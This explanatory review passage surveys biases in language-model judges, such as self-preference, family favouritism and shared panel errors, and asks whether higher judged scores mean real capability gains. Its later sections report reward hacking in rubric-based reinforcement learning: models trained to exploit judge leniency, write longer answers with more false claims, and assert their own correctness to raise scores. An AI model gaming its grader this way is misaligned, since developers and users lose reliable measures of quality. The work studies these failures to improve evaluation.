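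For open-ended answers, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three independent models as "gold" judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale as equally good. They then tested 20 other models on these equal pairs, showing each pair in both orders. For each model, they measured how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair.

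| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose a given answer by another model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models clearly favoured themselves and nine favoured others. Llama's score of zero doesn't show that it judged fairly, because it almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped. Whether the other models appear to favour themselves or others depends on GPT-5 and Gemini, the two models that set the standard. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude will appear to underrate its own answers when it is actually judging them more accurately.

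### Favouring the family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family bias with judges and competitors from four open-weight model families of 2024. Family bias is better measured by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Comparing how each judge scored its own family's answers and other answers instead gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

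Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect. Adding how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimate by 61%, which again points to familiarity but does not prove it. The 6.7 points probably understate the bias in stable verdicts, because the 55.4% of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties. Neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval's leaderboard were typically about 1 point apart.

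### Unrelated judges

The obvious precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the models under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping data. The leaderboard would also have to exclude the reserved family, and should exclude any model that learned from it. Few developers publish enough about their training data for others to check whether a model did.

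A judge from another company isn't automatically neutral either, as GPT-6 Luna's bias towards Anthropic's models showed.

If a related judge is unavoidable, instructions help little. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in which one came from a model related to it, and compared its verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. After a warning to be impartial, the gap was 18.3 points. Paraphrasing didn't help either, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap only to 15.6. Estimating the bias on similar comparisons that they had set aside, and then correcting for it, reduced the gap to 7.3. Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by making biased judges choose a winner separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity.

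### What a panel adds

Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges dilutes each judge's bias. In the worked example, GPT-4o and Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 55.1% and 36.8%. If their biases are equal and opposite, the average of about 46% is fair to both students. The panel's average would still be unfair to a third model that had learned from neither judge. If each judge adds 9 points for its own student, GPT-4o's student would have a 4.5-point advantage over the third model. An evaluator could avoid this by using only judges unrelated to either competitor in each comparison.

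Panels are less useful against errors that the judges share. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation r with each other, the panel is worth roughly

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent judges. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.34, three judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and ten to 2.5, and the total stays below 3 however many are added. The panel still did better than each of its members, and adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

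Other panels also provide fewer independent votes than they have judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

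Panels still help, as combining two judges did on Arena-Hard. But models trained on similar data may all learn the same preferences. In the formatting test in *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges chose headings and lists far more often than people did. A panel of those four would have had the same bias, and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable than it was.

### Audits of dependence

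Evaluators who can't see the training data can still look for signs of dependence in the models' mistakes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families on multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they counted how often both models failed beyond what the difficulty of the question would predict, and gave easy questions more weight:

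dependence = average of easiness × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0, minus the expected rate of joint failure)

Suppose 90% of the other models answer a question correctly, and each model in the pair has a 10% chance of failing. Independent models would both fail 1% of the time. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89, before averaging. A second measure counts how often the two models choose the same wrong option.

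Both measures showed links within and between model families, for example among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also predicted bias to some extent. The more a judge's mistakes resembled a model's, the more often its approvals of that model's answers were wrong, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures. On mathematics questions not used in the audit, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

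Majority voting by a panel of three judges was right in 84.7% of cases. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and using the audit to account for dependence as well raised it only to 88.2%. The audit is more useful for choosing judges, since it can show that a judge from another company makes the same mistakes as a model under test.

The measure can't detect a mistake that all the models share, because it estimates difficulty from the other models' failures. If every model gets a question wrong, the question's easiness is zero and the joint failure adds nothing to the measure, even though a panel of these models would unanimously approve the wrong answer. For open-ended answers, only human ratings can expose such an error.

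## Whether higher judged scores mean a more capable model

The model that a judge ranks first can be no better than its rivals at mathematics or factual recall, even if the judge is unrelated to every model it grades and ranks them as people would. A user choosing between models wants to know whether those with higher judged scores also do better on other tests. A developer who has raised a model's judged score wants to know whether the model's other abilities also improved, which is called transfer.

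Higher judged scores can indicate greater capability to a user but not to a developer. In a hypothetical example, developers test four models of increasing size on a judged benchmark and a factual exam, each scored out of 100. They then train the models to write friendlier and more detailed answers, and repeat both tests.

| Model | Judged score before | Exam before | Judged score after | Exam after |
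|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 35 | 39 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 65 | 59 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 80 | 69 |

The training raised every judged score by 15 points but lowered every exam score by 1, so a developer would be wrong to take the 15 points as a sign of greater knowledge. Across all eight pairs of scores the correlation is 0.89, and a line fitted to them would wrongly predict that the training raised exam scores by about 8 points. The larger models do better on both tests, so the correlation between the two scores is 1 both before and after the training, and a user can safely choose D over A on the judged score.

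### Correlations across models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the results of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores correlate. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one main factor, in 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites an earlier figure of 66% from 591 models. All the correlations between its benchmarks were positive, though the one between a programming test and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. Some of these correlations may come from as few as five models, so the low one is weak evidence against the general pattern.

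A general factor need not be a single skill. It could reflect differences in model size and the amount of training text, since increasing either would raise scores on almost any test. The five benchmarks in the smaller analysis all have answer keys, so that analysis doesn't show how closely judged scores correlate with the same factor.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the two kinds of benchmark by correlating the results of eight leading models of the time on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena and two large collections of mostly ground-truth tests, HELM and LiveBench.

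| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the lower correlations can't be ranked reliably. They are all positive, and would probably be higher if the comparison had included weak models. Human votes also correlated only moderately with the ground-truth tests, so a judge that copied people perfectly would do the same. Part of the disagreement between judged scores and test results therefore comes from the difference between what people like and what the tests measure.

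### Vicuna and the imitation models of 2023

Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on different amounts of conversation with ChatGPT and tested the results on MMLU and MT-Bench.

| Model | Conversation data, in tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, about 3,000 conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
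| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |

Training LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score and added 2 points on MMLU. Training it on the full dataset, which was 77 times as large, added another 10 points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have concluded that the extra data was worthless. The MT-Bench gain from the first 3,000 conversations was still progress for users, because LLaMA had often failed to answer requests at all, but it wasn't a gain in knowledge.

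Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined models that other developers had praised for nearly matching ChatGPT. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, then had about 70 crowd-workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. But the training did not raise the models' scores on MMLU, on a test of factual questions or on a programming test, and sometimes lowered them. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine learning method in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but got almost everything wrong.

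More imitation data didn't help, while a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test results. Training on a narrow task worked much better. Training on 6,000 generated examples that resembled the factual questions sharply raised the models' accuracy on such questions, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. So the imitation training failed to transfer to abilities that its data barely covered.

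The two studies got different MMLU results, although both used conversations shared on the same website. Vicuna's score rose with more data, but the imitation models' scores did not. The data mixtures and training settings differed, and neither study shows which difference mattered. Crowd-workers without expert knowledge missed the same errors as the model judges, so the problem also affects human raters.

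### What SOS-Bench contains

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure what judged benchmarks might miss. It groups 19 existing ground-truth benchmarks into three parts, with 152,380 items in total.

| Part | Items | Examples of contents |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | College-level and graduate-level questions, mathematics, programming, logic puzzles |
| Instruction following | 740 | Requests that a program can check, such as a ban on commas |
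| Safety | 129,090 | Attempts to get harmful answers, questions that reveal social bias |

The total is less impressive than it looks, because safety supplies 85% of the items and instruction following less than 1%. The instruction-following score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 0.5 for world knowledge. Despite its name, the world knowledge part includes mathematics and programming. One of the safety tests, WMDP, has questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model with less of that knowledge can score higher.

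The team compared versions of one base model, Llama 3 8B, trained on different collections of example answers. They downloaded other developers' versions where they could and trained the rest themselves. Versions trained on larger collections did better on all three parts of SOS-Bench, and a wide variety of prompts also helped. Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern. Versions of Mistral 7B showed the same trends, but more weakly.

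Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following. They show the results as plots and give no correlation coefficient for any of the three. Their conclusion can also be true even if there is a strong general factor. Scores rise together mainly because models differ in size and initial training, and the Llama versions they compare are the same in both.

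### What preference training changed

In the paper's clearest test of transfer, Feuer and colleagues compared each of three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after further training with direct preference optimisation on about 60,000 pairs of answers.

| Earlier training data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
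| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie version's judged score on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. All three versions scored lower on world knowledge, by small amounts that exceed the margin of error. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from chance. The Magpie version's safety score rose clearly, so some of the training did transfer, but the Arena-Hard scores alone don't show where.

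Across the six models in the table, Arena-Hard scores correlate at about −0.6 with both world knowledge and instruction following, and at about −0.2 with safety. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a strong positive one.

The training method also affected the results. Of five methods tried on the UltraChat version, the three that raised Arena-Hard scores most had the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO slightly improved both but lowered the safety score by almost 5 points. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for this version, with a judged gain from direct preference optimisation of either 4.6 or 9.4 points and a change in safety of either +0.6 or −1.1. Both sets of figures show a large judged gain and small changes elsewhere.

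### How judges weighed style and correctness

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's judging prompt to find out what the judges rewarded. Under the new prompt, each judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
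|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The paper's title is based partly on these figures, but they don't show that style decided the verdicts. A judge that formed a general impression and then scored every criterion to match would produce much the same table. The team's analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports this explanation, because correctness, completeness and style depended about equally on a single factor. The prompt also defined good style as varied wording without formulaic lists, which differs from the length and formatting effects that style control removes. Safety scores were nearly identical for most models, which limits how strongly they could correlate with any other score.

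In a second, more direct test of the judge, the researchers altered every answer from their highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to each answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Rude, sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the original score was 40, the false facts would lower it to about 35 and the sarcasm to less than 2. The judge treated the errors leniently, but the changes to the answers were not equal in size. In the published example, the false fact is one reversed sentence in a long answer about building a chatbot, while the sarcasm runs through the whole text. Shortening also removed helpful tips and code comments, so it changed content as well as style. The experiment shows that this judge often let one planted error pass, as graders with HealthBench's rubrics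 did two years later, but it doesn't measure how much weight the judge gives tone relative to accuracy.

When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, the ranking of models hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the judge's scores depend little on subject knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the higher-ranked models have more general ability, so they keep their places when the subject changes.

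Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed schematic adherence as a measure of how closely judges follow their own criteria. It is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that a regression can predict from its verdicts on the separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives values from 0.10 for a DeepSeek model to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.10, nine tenths of the variation comes from unstated preferences or chance.

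### Judges and rubrics as training rewards

Preference training uses a fixed set of verdicts, whereas with rubric rewards the judge grades new answers throughout training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + random error

Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by exploiting the judge's biases, which researchers call reward hacking. Quality rises if better answers are easy to find, but once they become hard to find, the model can still raise its score through reward hacking.

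In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on HealthBench Hard. Both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept climbing to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this split, because it would have produced two curves of the same shape. On a science benchmark, the score from Claude fell by almost 22 points from its peak.

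The team reduced the decline by leaving a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. In the science test, this raised the average late in training from 50.4% to about 57% but hardly changed the peak. A developer who could afford regular checks with the stronger judge might do as well by stopping training early.

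Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

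The two judges also led to different HealthBench scores. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

The panel of three judges preferred the strong-judge medical model to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when comparing overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained version for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

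The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalised faults or required the judge to check whether a claim was true. After training, the model's answers were longer, made more claims and contained more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, not a proven cause. They also ran each training set-up only once and relied on model judges for the verdicts without a rubric. But length bias normally leads such judges to favour longer answers, so it can't easily explain why they preferred the untrained model.

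A judge can also score an answer higher because the answer claims to be correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some models had learned to assert that their answers were correct. When a judge regraded those answers with instructions not to reward such assertions alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In *QUBRIC* (2026), changing the judge changed the trained model's habits. With a Claude Sonnet model as judge, longer answers scored higher, and the trained model reached its length limit more often.

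### Training that raised both kinds of score

Some models trained with a judge have improved on ground-truth benchmarks too. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave the judge source documents that the model under training never saw. The model reached 71.7% of the possible reward on new rubric questions. It also outperformed its base model on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on two sets of graduate-level science questions from GPQA. None of these tests came from the training documents. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on science rubrics with a very small judge also improved on the harder GPQA set. That result covers one family of models and one training set-up.

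These gains are evidence of transfer, and they make it hard to argue that judged rewards teach only style. Both projects used scientific and technical questions that require reasoning, which is close to what the tests measure, and the judge in the first could check answers against documents. Feuer and colleagues' preference pairs, by contrast, covered general chat. Transfer seems more likely when the judge can recognise a correct answer and the training questions require the same skill as the test. Similarly, imitation worked in 2023 when it was narrow but not when it was broad.

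Instruction following is a less certain example. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model for 50 steps on about 320 prompts with criteria written by experts, using a judge that cost about $12 to run. On IFEval, a separate test that a program can grade, results were the same or better for eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall gain could be chance (p = 0.28). A short run on so few prompts could easily miss a modest effect, so the result isn't evidence against transfer either.

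Even if a model trained on a judge's verdicts outperforms its base model, the verdicts may not have caused the improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially on checkable tasks even when the reward was spurious. Further training may bring out abilities that the base model already had. This matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for a judge.

The design of *ARES* (2026) can separate these effects. It starts several copies of Qwen3 4B from the same point and trains one with a rubric and a judge. Another copy continues ordinary training on the same source documents, a third learns to reproduce the reference answers, and a fourth gets a simple right-or-wrong reward. All the copies are then tested on two judged benchmarks, HealthBench and WritingBench, and on five benchmarks with checkable results, which cover knowledge, mathematics, programming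 and instruction following. If the copy trained with the judge leads only on the two judged benchmarks, it has probably learned what graders score highly. A lead on all seven would be much better evidence that it is more capable.
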